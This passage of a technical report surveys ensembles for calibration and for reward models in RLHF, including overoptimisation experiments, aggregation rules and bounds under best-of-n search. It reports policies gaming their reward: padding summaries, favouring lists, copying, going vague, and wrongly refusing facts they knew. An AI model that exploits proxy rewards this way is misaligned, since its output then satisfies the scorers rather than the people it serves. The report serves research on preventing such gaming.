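This is a practical problem because some training methods already make networks underconfident. One is mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. With mixup and only 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, the ECE rose from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for an ensemble of four and 13.9% for an ensemble of fifteen. The Brier score improved throughout, from 0.464 to 0.432, so that score alone would not have revealed the problem.

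The remedy is to average the networks' predictions and then apply temperature scaling once, to the average. On CIFAR-100 this gave an ECE of 3.4% with no loss of accuracy. It also worked in one test under distribution shift. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, single networks trained with mixup had an ECE of 6.6%, their plain average 15.1%, and the rescaled average 1.7%. But Ovadia and colleagues found that, for single networks, a temperature chosen on unshifted data worked less well as the shift grew, so engineers shouldn't assume the method will work under every shift.

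### Why members can be confidently wrong together

Rahaman and Thiery found that ensembles were more overconfident on images further from the training data. They sorted CIFAR-10 test images by their distance from the nearest training image and gave them to ensembles of 30 networks. Predictions became less certain on more distant images, as they should when the training data no longer determine the answer, but accuracy fell faster than confidence.

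Neural networks are overconfident partly because of how they turn their internal scores into probabilities. Many are built from units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. As an input moves in a straight line away from the data, such a network's score for each class eventually changes at a constant rate. With two classes, the probability of the first is then σ(s × t), ignoring a constant, where t is the distance travelled and s is the rate at which the first class's score rises relative to the second's.

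Suppose three members have rates of 0.5, 1 and 2. At a distance of 1, they give the first class probabilities of 62%, 73% and 88%, which average 74%. At a distance of 10, all three are above 99%, and so is the average. They converge because all three rates have the same sign. If the third rate were −2, the average at a distance of 10 would be about 66%. Pixel values are limited, so real images can't be arbitrarily far away, but the example shows that members can differ near the data and still give the same confident answer far from it.

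The signs will often match, because the members have the same architecture and learned from the same examples, so all of them may rely on a misleading feature such as the surgical ink in the skin-cancer pictures. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, for example, trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and showed it letters, for which no answer could be right. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. They disagreed more on letters that looked unlike any digit, so the ensemble gives a useful warning about some unfamiliar inputs. The warning is weakest when an input misleadingly resembles something in the training data.

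Such errors can remain common even with the best method. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mixture of these and 60 others. Ensembles did better than every other method, but fewer than 65% of their predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right. Diet and colleagues describe another comparison in which ensembles did slightly better than the other methods. No method's uncertainty rose enough under shift, and the networks became more confident as the shift grew more severe.

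### What changes with large language models

The calibration figures above come from classifiers, most of them small by current standards, that choose from a fixed list of classes. These figures are weak evidence about large language models, which write open-ended answers. Gillis and Trappenberg treat uncertainty in language models as an emerging area adjacent to their main subject.

The most important difference is probably the cost of training each member independently, since few organisations can afford to train five large language models from scratch. A cheaper option is to add several adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, to one existing model, or to give the same model several wordings of a question. The ensemble's members then share nearly everything they learned in the original training. The results of Fort and colleagues suggest that such members would disagree less than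 independently trained ones, and so do less to correct overconfidence, but those results come from image classifiers and can't establish this for language models.

The older experiments also show that a convincing test can't just compare an ensemble with one of its own members, because a single larger model might bring the same improvement. The test should also adjust the single model's temperature on held-out data, and adjust the ensemble's in the same way after averaging. Otherwise, the ensemble could look better because of an improvement that one extra parameter would have given the single model, or look worse because of underconfidence that is easy to correct.

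## Do several reward models stop a policy from exploiting one?

Combining several reward models usually delays reward hacking and makes it less severe, but doesn't reliably stop it. An ensemble helps when the policy finds an answer that only one or two members overrate. It gives no protection when all the members overrate the same thing. This happened repeatedly in experiments with human preference data, where the members gave high scores to lists and overlong summaries, for example.

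### Testing without human judges

To test whether an ensemble works, researchers must repeatedly compare the proxy score with true quality. Many use Gao and colleagues' test bed, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges and smaller proxy models learn from its preference labels. The original gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion.

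The rise and fall of the gold score followed a simple curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Then

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × log d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how strongly overoptimisation then lowers the score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

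For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at a distance of 2.5. Halving b doubles both numbers. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their decline came later. An ensemble might have the same effect. If an experiment below stops before the new peak, its results can't show whether the ensemble delayed the decline or prevented it.

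The test bed also can't detect errors in the gold model, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition. If it overrates long answers, long answers count as good. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is the gap between labels and what people want. They also warn that the results may not transfer to real reward models, whose errors may be substantially correlated.

### Three rules for combining the scores

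Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three aggregation rules. If k members give an answer the scores R₁, R₂, …, R_k, the rules are

mean: R = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k

worst case: R = the lowest of R₁, R₂, …, R_k

uncertainty-weighted: R = mean − λ × variance

The variance measures the members' disagreement, as in the ambiguity decomposition, and λ sets how much that disagreement lowers the score. Coste and colleagues call the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules conservative because both lower an answer's score when the members disagree about it.

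A made-up example shows what each rule protects against. Five members score three answers, and λ is 0.5.

| Answer | True quality | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good | 1.0 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B: fools one member | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C: fools every member | 0.0 | 2.0, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

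The mean reduces one member's error to a fifth of its size, but a large enough error can still change the ranking, and here the mean ranks B above A. Both conservative rules rank A above B. The worst-case rule works as long as at least one member doesn't score the answer too high, but a single score that is too low can make a good answer rank poorly. The uncertainty-weighted rule is less drastic but needs a value for λ. No rule helps with C, because the members' scores for it agree.

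The worst-case rule also requires the members' scores to be on the same scale, and ordinary training doesn't ensure this. A reward model learns only from differences between two answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to all its scores for that prompt would fit the data equally well. If one member scored every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others did, its score would always be the minimum, and the ensemble would rank those answers exactly as that member does. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

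### The case for conservative rules

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a version of the gold-model test bed. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. People who label preferences often disagree about a quarter of the time or more, so in some experiments they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels. Each ensemble had five members, fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same data. The members differed only in the random starting values of the final scoring layer and in the order of the data.

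In best-of-n sampling, the team went up to n = 12,500, which took about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor for 1,000 prompts. With proxies of 44 million parameters, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. The gold score did not decline under either conservative rule, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy.

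Reinforcement learning, for which the team used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. With the ensemble, adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times heavier, with a weight of 0.2, which kept the policy so close to its starting point that it improved much less.

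The members' disagreement during PPO suggests why the conservative rules helped. With noisy labels, disagreement grew to about 2.5 times its initial level when the policy trained on the mean score, but only to about 1.2 times when it trained on the uncertainty-weighted score. Training on the mean seems to have led the policy towards answers like B in the example, which a few members overrate.

Enlarging the ensemble from three members to four made a noticeable difference, but a fifth usually added little. Correlated errors among members would produce this pattern, because the effective number of members then levels off quickly. The gains persisted with larger proxies and more training data, but "no overoptimisation" applies only to the range tested. The best-of-n experiments ended at a KL divergence of about 8.4, so they can't rule out a later peak.

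### A harder test with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues found a weaker effect. Two of their three tasks, summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR) and giving helpful replies in a conversation, used human preference data. In the third, XSum/NLI, the policy had to write summaries that were factually consistent with the source, and the reward models learned from examples labelled for whether one text follows from another.

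Their main innovation was to vary pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They pretrained five models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. A "pretrain ensemble" contains five reward models with different pretraining seeds, while a "fine-tune ensemble" contains five that share a pretraining seed and differ only in fine-tuning.

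The 25 models scored similarly on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their average accuracy on TL;DR was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one only 43% of the time if they shared pretraining and 26% of the time if they didn't.

Errors were also harder to detect with reward models that shared the same pretraining. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points higher than a random summary on average. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by other models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 points when scored by models with different pretraining. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the original pretraining run and its fine-tuning, and scoring with models from the same pretraining run revealed only about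 half of that excess.

The team used a still larger reward model as the evaluator to compare ensembles. The table gives the win rate, the percentage of prompts for which this evaluator scored the selected answer above one from the starting model. The ensembles used the mean rule, with n = 64 for TL;DR and n = 32 for helpfulness.

| Task and size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
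|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Pretrain ensembles did best in every row of the table, but a larger single model can do as well, as with image classifiers. An ensemble of five models with 770 million parameters each, 3.85 billion in total, did about as well on TL;DR as one model with 3 billion. Five models of 220 million did clearly worse than one of 770 million. An engineer who has the resources for a larger reward model may therefore do better to train that first.

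The choice of aggregation rule mattered less than it had for Coste and colleagues. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the conservative rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on TL;DR.

In reinforcement learning, the team trained separate policies with different KL penalties. The next table shows the evaluator's score on TL;DR as the penalty weight falls from 0.03 to 0.01. A lower weight lets the policy move further from its starting point, so a drop in score means that the extra optimisation made the summaries worse.

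| Size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.46 → −1.78 | −0.46 → −1.31 | −0.34 → −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 1.85 → 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.59 → 1.73 | 2.09 → 2.36 | 2.00 → 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, every method overoptimised, though the pretrain ensemble's score fell the least. At 770 million parameters, only the pretrain ensemble avoided a decline. A conservative rule that subtracts the standard deviation from the mean didn't prevent overoptimisation with the smallest pretrain ensemble either, as its score fell from −0.25 to −0.96.

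These scores may still be too favourable, because the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models and could share their errors. The team therefore repeated the comparison for the largest reward models, using as evaluator PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen that data. Ensembles again did better than single models, but this comparison revealed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the policies trained with reinforcement learning moved further from their starting point.

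### The errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which the trained policies' outputs had drifted far from the preference data. They found five such changes, and pretrain ensembles prevented none of them:

- **Lists.** The share of helpful replies in list format rose to about 50%, for the ensemble and for three of its members. In the preference data it was about 8%, among preferred and rejected replies alike.
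- **Length.** TL;DR summaries doubled in length. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nothing close to this.
- **Copying.** The longest stretch of text that a TL;DR summary shared with its post also doubled, though the preference data showed only a slight preference for copying.
- **Brevity.** Training for factual consistency quickly made XSum/NLI summaries shorter.
- **Vagueness.** Those summaries also contained fewer numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to contradict its source.

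A policy can turn a weak preference into a strong one, as with length and copying. If people choose the longer of two summaries slightly more often, every reward model in the ensemble can learn to score longer summaries slightly higher. The training pairs rarely include summaries twice the normal length, so the data don't show where the benefit of length ends. The reward models all extrapolate in the same direction, and the policy keeps adding length.

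The lists are harder to explain, since the team found no such preference in the data. The members had different pretraining seeds but shared an architecture, a text collection and preference labels. Any of these could have produced the shared error, and the experiment doesn't show which did.

Such errors also defeat the conservative rules, because every member overrates the answer, as with answer C in the example.

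### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Coste and colleagues conclude that ensembles can prevent overoptimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that they only reduce it. The kind of diversity can't explain this difference, because the reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles differed only by fine-tuning seed. That turned out to be the weaker kind of ensemble, so they should have seen more overoptimisation.

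The labels are a more likely reason. Coste and colleagues flipped some of theirs at random. Random mistakes make each reward model less accurate, but they don't give all the models the same bias, such as a preference for longer answers. Human labels can contain consistent biases, and training five models on the same labels doesn't remove them.

The results also depend on the evaluator. In Coste and colleagues' work, the gold model both produced the labels and judged the final answers, so the evaluation treated any bias in that model as true quality. Eisenstein and colleagues used a judge independent of the training data and also examined the answers. They note that they trained each policy roughly to convergence, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked the score during a run, when the policy may not yet have found the highest-scoring answers at that distance from the starting model.

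But ensembles can fail even with artificial labels. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, also used a gold model, with 8 billion parameters, and a policy with 7 billion. They tested ensembles of four reward models under both conservative rules. They report that most of the existing methods they tried still overoptimised, and attribute the ensembles' failures to members that consistently overrate unfamiliar answers. They were promoting a rival method, so an independent replication would be useful. Their result may be compatible with that of Coste and colleagues, who needed a KL penalty as well as an ensemble to stop overoptimisation in PPO.

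They did find that their proxy was less reliable on unfamiliar answers. They used a language model to estimate which words could plausibly come next in the reward model's training data, and classed an answer as unfamiliar if it contained any word outside that range. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving familiar answers but on only 58.1% of those involving unfamiliar ones, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Their method penalises unfamiliar words directly instead of relying on disagreement between the members. The gold score kept rising in their experiments, but the method depends on the reward model being right about familiar answers, so it wouldn't correct a bias the model had already learned from people's preferences.

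### An early warning about disagreement

The uncertainty-weighted rule relies on ensemble members disagreeing more where they are more wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022) had already found that this relationship can be weak, in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They fine-tuned ensembles from a single pretrained model to judge summaries, giving each member its own random final layer and its own resample of the data.

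To measure errors exactly, they trained an "oracle" model on the full set of human comparisons and used its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from the oracle and compared the members' disagreement on each pair of summaries with the ensemble's error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than about 13% of the variation in error. This weak correlation probably explains why choosing training examples by disagreement had not helped.

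Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. They thought that staying close to that model lets a reward model learn from few labels but also keeps the members from differing. The later results from pretrain ensembles support this suspicion, but some reward hacks remained, so separate pretraining isn't a full remedy.

Disagreement between reward models could be a poor guide to ordinary errors and still expose some of the answers that exploit one member of the ensemble. This may explain why it helped Coste and colleagues as much as it did, even though Gleave and Irving found only a weak signal. Gleave and Irving measured disagreement on an existing set of summaries and never trained a policy against their ensemble. Optimisation produces more extreme answers, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed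 less and less about a policy's outputs as training went on.

### Cheaper versions

Using an ensemble of five reward models means storing and running all five throughout the policy's training. Several methods reduce the memory and computation required, but most do so by making the models share more parameters.

One option is to give a single pretrained model several low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

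new weights = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Five members can therefore share one copy of W and store only their own small matrices. Zhai and colleagues (2023) combined a set of such adapters with a penalty for uncertainty. To save more memory, members can share the whole network except the final layer. According to Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that adapters worked better against reward hacking than separate final layers.

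Weight averaging goes further and leaves only one model to run. Ramé and colleagues (2024) proposed it for reward models under the name WARM, short for weight averaged reward models. The engineer fine-tunes several reward models from the same starting point, averages their weights and uses the result as a single model. Suppose member i has weights θ̄ + δᵢ, where θ̄ is the average, so the differences δᵢ add up to zero. If these differences are small, the member's score for an answer is approximately

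Rᵢ ≈ R(θ̄) + (slope of R at θ̄) × δᵢ

Averaging over the members removes the last term, leaving R(θ̄), the score of the merged model. Weight averaging therefore approximates the mean rule with less compute. It can't provide a conservative rule by itself, because a single model has no disagreement to penalise. It also requires the members' weights to stay close together, so separately pretrained models can't be merged by simple averaging. As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, both the adapter method and WARM rely only on differences in fine-tuning.

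Fu and Xue create the variety inside one reward model instead. They start from a mixture of experts, a network in which some layers have several parallel versions, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each word. Their version has one expert that is always active and seven others, all of which begin as identical copies. After training on preference data, they merge the experts into an ordinary layer:

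merged weights = 0.75 × shared expert + 0.25 × weighted average of the other seven

They adjust the weights in that average on 1,000 preference pairs. With a base model of 1.1 billion parameters, the merged model took about two hours to train, compared with one hour for a standard reward model and four for an ensemble of four. It scored answers as fast as the standard model, while the ensemble took four times as long.

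The merged model reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. With the standard model, the gold score rose during PPO and then collapsed. With the merged model, the score also fell after its peak but stayed well above the standard model's. Merged models that used four or six of the routed experts at a time during training generally reached higher gold scores than the ensembles and a WARM model made from three reward models.

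The advantage over a plain ensemble was small when another language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compared the final answers. The six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons against the mean ensemble and lost 17.6%, with the rest tied, while the four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The reward models were also weak. On one test of helpfulness, the best merged model agreed with human preferences 57.6% of the time, and the standard model 44.6%, which is worse than guessing. The gold model had learned from the same preference data, so it could have missed errors it shared with the reward models.

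### What newer reward models get wrong

Most of these experiments use models that are small by 2026 standards. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a larger test bed, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Its new scaling law, which relates performance to the amount of optimisation and preference data, fitted the results closely for both best-of-n and another optimisation method. The law describes overoptimisation at this larger scale, but it doesn't show how much an ensemble would help.

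Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, provide evidence about shared weaknesses in more recent reward models. They tested eight openly available models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers, one sound and one with a deliberate fault. There were 13 types of fault, including invented authority, missing steps in an argument, and the removal of necessary caveats. In the legal and policy examples, the faulty answers were almost exactly as long as the sound ones, so they could not be identified by length.

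Average accuracy ranged from 68% to 84%, and every model was weak on at least one type of fault. Some weaknesses were limited to a few models: on one type of false authority, two models scored the sound answer higher only 34% and 44% of the time, while the other six did so at least 84% of the time. A median or majority vote would probably correct many of those errors. But on one type of faulty reasoning, only one of the eight models exceeded 70%, and the average across all eight was 62%. An ensemble would help less there if the models failed on the same pairs, which can't be determined from these averages.

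Size didn't solve the problem either, since the model with 20 billion parameters had a lower average than two smaller ones. Liu and colleagues edited each reward model's final layer to make it less sensitive to features associated with known faults. This raised accuracy on the targeted types by an average of 21.1 percentage points. Unlike an ensemble, the edit can correct an error that every model shares, but someone must first identify the error and collect examples of it.

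## How does an ensemble fare when something searches for its errors?

An ensemble usually still beats a single model when a system searches for outputs with high scores, but its accuracy on ordinary outputs is a poor guide to how well it will do. The search favours outputs that the ensemble overrates, so the selected output is overrated more than a typical one, and the problem grows as the search widens. How much an ensemble helps depends on how much error its members share and how often they make extreme mistakes.

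### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Suppose a reward model scores 99.9% of random answers perfectly but gives its highest score to the remaining 0.1%, which are bad. Best-of-n sampling then picks a bad answer whenever one appears among the candidates. The chance of that is 3% with 32 candidates, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n with an imperfect reward model can get worse once n passes a critical value. In one of their tests, on the GSM8K dataset of school-level maths problems, accuracy rose with n at first and then fell.

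Averages can also mislead by mixing easy comparisons with the ones that matter. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had the language model GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all the answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good answers overall. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random choice, partly because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, which left two thirds of the pairs tied.

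*Valuing Winners* (2026) separates two measures of what goes wrong. Overstatement is the chosen option's score minus its true quality. Regret is the true quality of the best option minus that of the chosen one. Regret depends only on which option the system picks, so an ensemble can reduce overstatement without improving the choice much.

### A bound on the overstatement

Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on overstatement for a panel of reward models or other judges. The system draws K candidates and keeps the one with the highest mean score. Let z be the error in a candidate's mean score. They assume that z averages zero and has thin tails, meaning that for every λ,

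average of exp(λz) ≤ exp(λ²v/2)

For a normal distribution, v is the variance of the panel's mean error. The derivation takes four steps:

1. The chosen candidate's error cannot exceed the largest of the K errors, so a limit on the average of the largest error is enough.
2. For any positive λ, exp(λ × largest error) is one of the K terms exp(λz₁), …, exp(λz_K), so it cannot exceed their sum. The average of that sum is at most K × exp(λ²v/2).
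3. The exponential function curves upwards, so the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives: average largest error ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2.
4. The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), which gives

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K)

The table applies this to 32 candidates and judges whose errors each have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 with one another. The variance formula for correlated members gives v. The last two columns show averages, assuming true quality is also normally distributed with a variance of 1. They use a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which multiplies the noise's share of the score variance by the standard deviation of the scores and by the average value of the largest of K standard normal draws (about 2.07 for K = 32).

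| Panel | v | Bound on overstatement | Average overstatement | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.63 | 1.46 | 0.61 |
| Four judges | 0.625 | 2.08 | 1.01 | 0.45 |
| Infinitely many judges | 0.5 | 1.86 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

A wider search can cancel the gain from adding judges. One judge choosing among 32 candidates, four choosing among 256, and infinitely many choosing among 1,024 all have the same bound.

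A similar argument bounds regret. The chosen candidate has the highest score, so it can be worse than the best candidate by at most its own error minus the best candidate's error. The expected regret is therefore at most 2√(2v log K). This bound is very loose. In simulations of 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and K, average regret never exceeded 12% of the bound. The formulas are more useful for seeing how panel size trades off against search than for predicting the loss.

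The candidates need not be independent, and the search may use earlier scores to decide what to try next. But the errors must still average zero and have thin tails given everything the search has learned. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated training can break this condition by moving the policy towards answers the judges overrate.

### The test of 31 panels

To see how real judges behave, Afrin and Shihab took five reward models from three model families and tested all 31 panels they could form. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 GSM8K problems, and an exact check showed which answers were right. Every panel scored the same answers, and the results come from 120 problems set aside for testing.

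The five-judge panel reduced score inflation by 0.107 compared with the average single judge, on a scale where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. It raised the quality of the selected answers by 0.028, or nearly three more right answers per 100 problems. The 95% interval for that gain was 0.003 to 0.058, so the true gain could be close to zero.

No aggregation rule reliably beat the plain mean on quality. With all five judges and 32 candidates, the mean picked a right answer for 10.0% of the 120 problems. The minimum, a penalty for disagreement and a weighting based on error correlations each reached 10.8%, which is one more problem. The judge that had looked best on other data reached 7.5% when used alone. Perfect selection would have reached about 37%, so every rule failed on most of the problems that had a right answer among the candidates.

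These results cover one task and one weak generator, which solved only 3% of the problems per attempt. Afrin and Shihab also tried to calculate a certificate, a limit on the chosen answer's error that holds with a stated probability, from 80 pairs of answers. The estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the certificate did not exclude any level of error for any panel. A useful certificate would have needed roughly 100,000 pairs.

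### When a policy trains against the panel

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning changes the generator, so a few wrong verdicts can affect how it answers in general. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored 0.5. With a lenient judge, the models learned to answer every question, so the researchers made the judges stricter.

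The strict judges often rejected right answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included only twelve about such capitals that the model already answered correctly, and one judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training on that judge's verdicts, the model refused to answer 98% of the questions about former-state capitals that it had previously got right, even though none of these were in its training set. It had not forgotten the answers, since it got 94% of the refused questions right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

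A majority vote of five judges did little to prevent this. At the same strictness, the panel rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two models then refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. Although the judges came from different laboratories, they tended to reject the same right answers. In a comparison of four of them, when one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem, because models trained with equally frequent random rejections had similar totals.

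Both the strict use of the judges and the judges' knowledge contributed to the fault. At its default setting, the same judge caused no such refusals, though its model gave more wrong answers. Yue and Vance also tried training without a judge, rewarding each model for giving the answer that most of its own samples had agreed on before training. Those models refused only 9% and 11% of the capitals.

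### What heavy-tailed errors change

The bound also fails if extreme errors are too common. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so a wide search is likely to find one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the largest of n errors can grow in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for normal tails and below 1 for heavy ones. Going from 32 to 1,024 candidates multiplies this quantity by 1.4 when θ is 2, but by 4 when θ is 0.5.

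A KL penalty may not help. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with heavy-tailed errors a policy can gain any amount of proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy could raise the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This would add at least 1 to the expected reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. If the errors were normally distributed with variance 1, the same change would produce a divergence of about 500. The policy's average true quality hardly changes, because it writes almost the same answers. The proof does not show that training will find such a policy.

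Heavy tails also make the aggregation rule more important, because the median protects far better than the mean against isolated extreme errors. If five members have independent errors with this 1/t³ tail, their mean is too high by at least a large amount t mainly when one member's error exceeds 5t. The probability of that is about 5/(5t)³, which is 1/25 of the figure for a single member but falls no faster as t grows. The median is too high by at least t only if three or more members are, which has a probability of about 10/t⁹.

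Current reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones on tens of thousands of texts and found the scores mostly looked thin-tailed, which suggests the errors are too. But thin-tailed errors can still mislead a search if their size depends on quality. Suppose a judge scores very good and very bad answers exactly but is erratic about mediocre ones. Its errors can average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores will go to mediocre answers that it happens to overrate. Kwa and colleagues think some dependence of this kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall.

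### Lessons from image classifiers

The harshest case studied in image classifiers is an adversary who makes small changes to an image so that the system misclassifies it. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined three defences that each combined several weaker ones. An adversary who adapted to the combination could defeat all three with only slight changes to the images. The researchers concluded that combining weak defences is not enough to produce a strong one.

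Some later researchers were more hopeful. *ATHENA* (2020) argues that weak defences can complement each other if there are many of them and they are diverse. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves a result much like Condorcet's: if an attack fools each model independently and less than half the time, its chance of fooling a majority falls exponentially as models are added. But that reasoning starts from an attack on the single best model. Independence is least likely to hold when an adversary targets the whole ensemble, because the adversary then looks for an input that fools many members at once.

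A safer approach is to prove that no small change to a given image can alter the answer. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) considers systems that accept an answer only when all members agree. An altered image must fool every member to fool such a system, so a proof for any one member on a given original image also protects the ensemble on that image. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) combined members that each had some proven robustness and got a lower proven error rate than a single model. When the members shared an architecture, the best weights for combining them were nearly equal, so the method did about as well as a plain average.

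An ensemble of provably robust classifiers can still be weak if its aggregation rule is wrong. A cascading ensemble consults its members in turn and uses the first answer proven to withstand small changes to the image. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) shows that this proof does not carry over to the ensemble, because a small change can alter which member answers. Under attack, cascading ensembles did markedly worse than their best single member. The paper also proposes a weighted vote whose guarantees do hold, and finds that it could bring a significant improvement if the members have the right balance of diversity and similarity.

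## Does optimising several objectives prevent collapse onto one?

Training on several objectives prevents collapse onto a single objective only if a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on another. Even then, the model's answers might still not vary, because all the objectives may favour the same answer.

### Why two objectives are not two estimates

Imagine a summariser that receives one score for coverage and another for accuracy, and can produce three summaries.

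| Summary | Coverage | Accuracy | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Summary A scores 14 for coverage and 0 for accuracy. Coverage and accuracy are different things, so both scores can be exactly right if A is thorough but full of mistakes. In that case, the gap between the scores reflects a real feature of the summary, and there is no error for averaging to cancel. If both scores were estimates of the same quantity, at least one of them would have to be wrong by 7 or more.

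Summary A has the highest unweighted sum of coverage and accuracy, so a policy trained on that sum can still collapse onto coverage. Scoring each summary by the lower of its two scores favours B, the only summary that does reasonably well on both.

A weighted sum can also pick B, but only within a narrow range of weights. With a weight of w on coverage and 1 − w on accuracy, the totals for A, B and C are 14w, 6 and 9(1 − w), so B wins only if w is between 1/3 and 3/7. If B had scored 5 on both objectives, it would not win at any weight, because A would beat it whenever w was above 0.36 and C would beat it whenever w was below 0.44.

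Using the minimum also has a drawback, since one faulty objective can determine the result. If noise lowered B's accuracy score from 6 to −1, B would have the lowest minimum of the three, and the rule would pick a lopsided summary. A badly chosen scale causes a similar problem. Between summaries that score (6, 6) and (3, 7), the rule picks the balanced one. If the engineer multiplies the coverage scores by ten, they become (60, 6) and (30, 7). Accuracy is now the lower score in both cases, so coverage has no influence and the rule picks the second summary.

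### Training for the worst-off group

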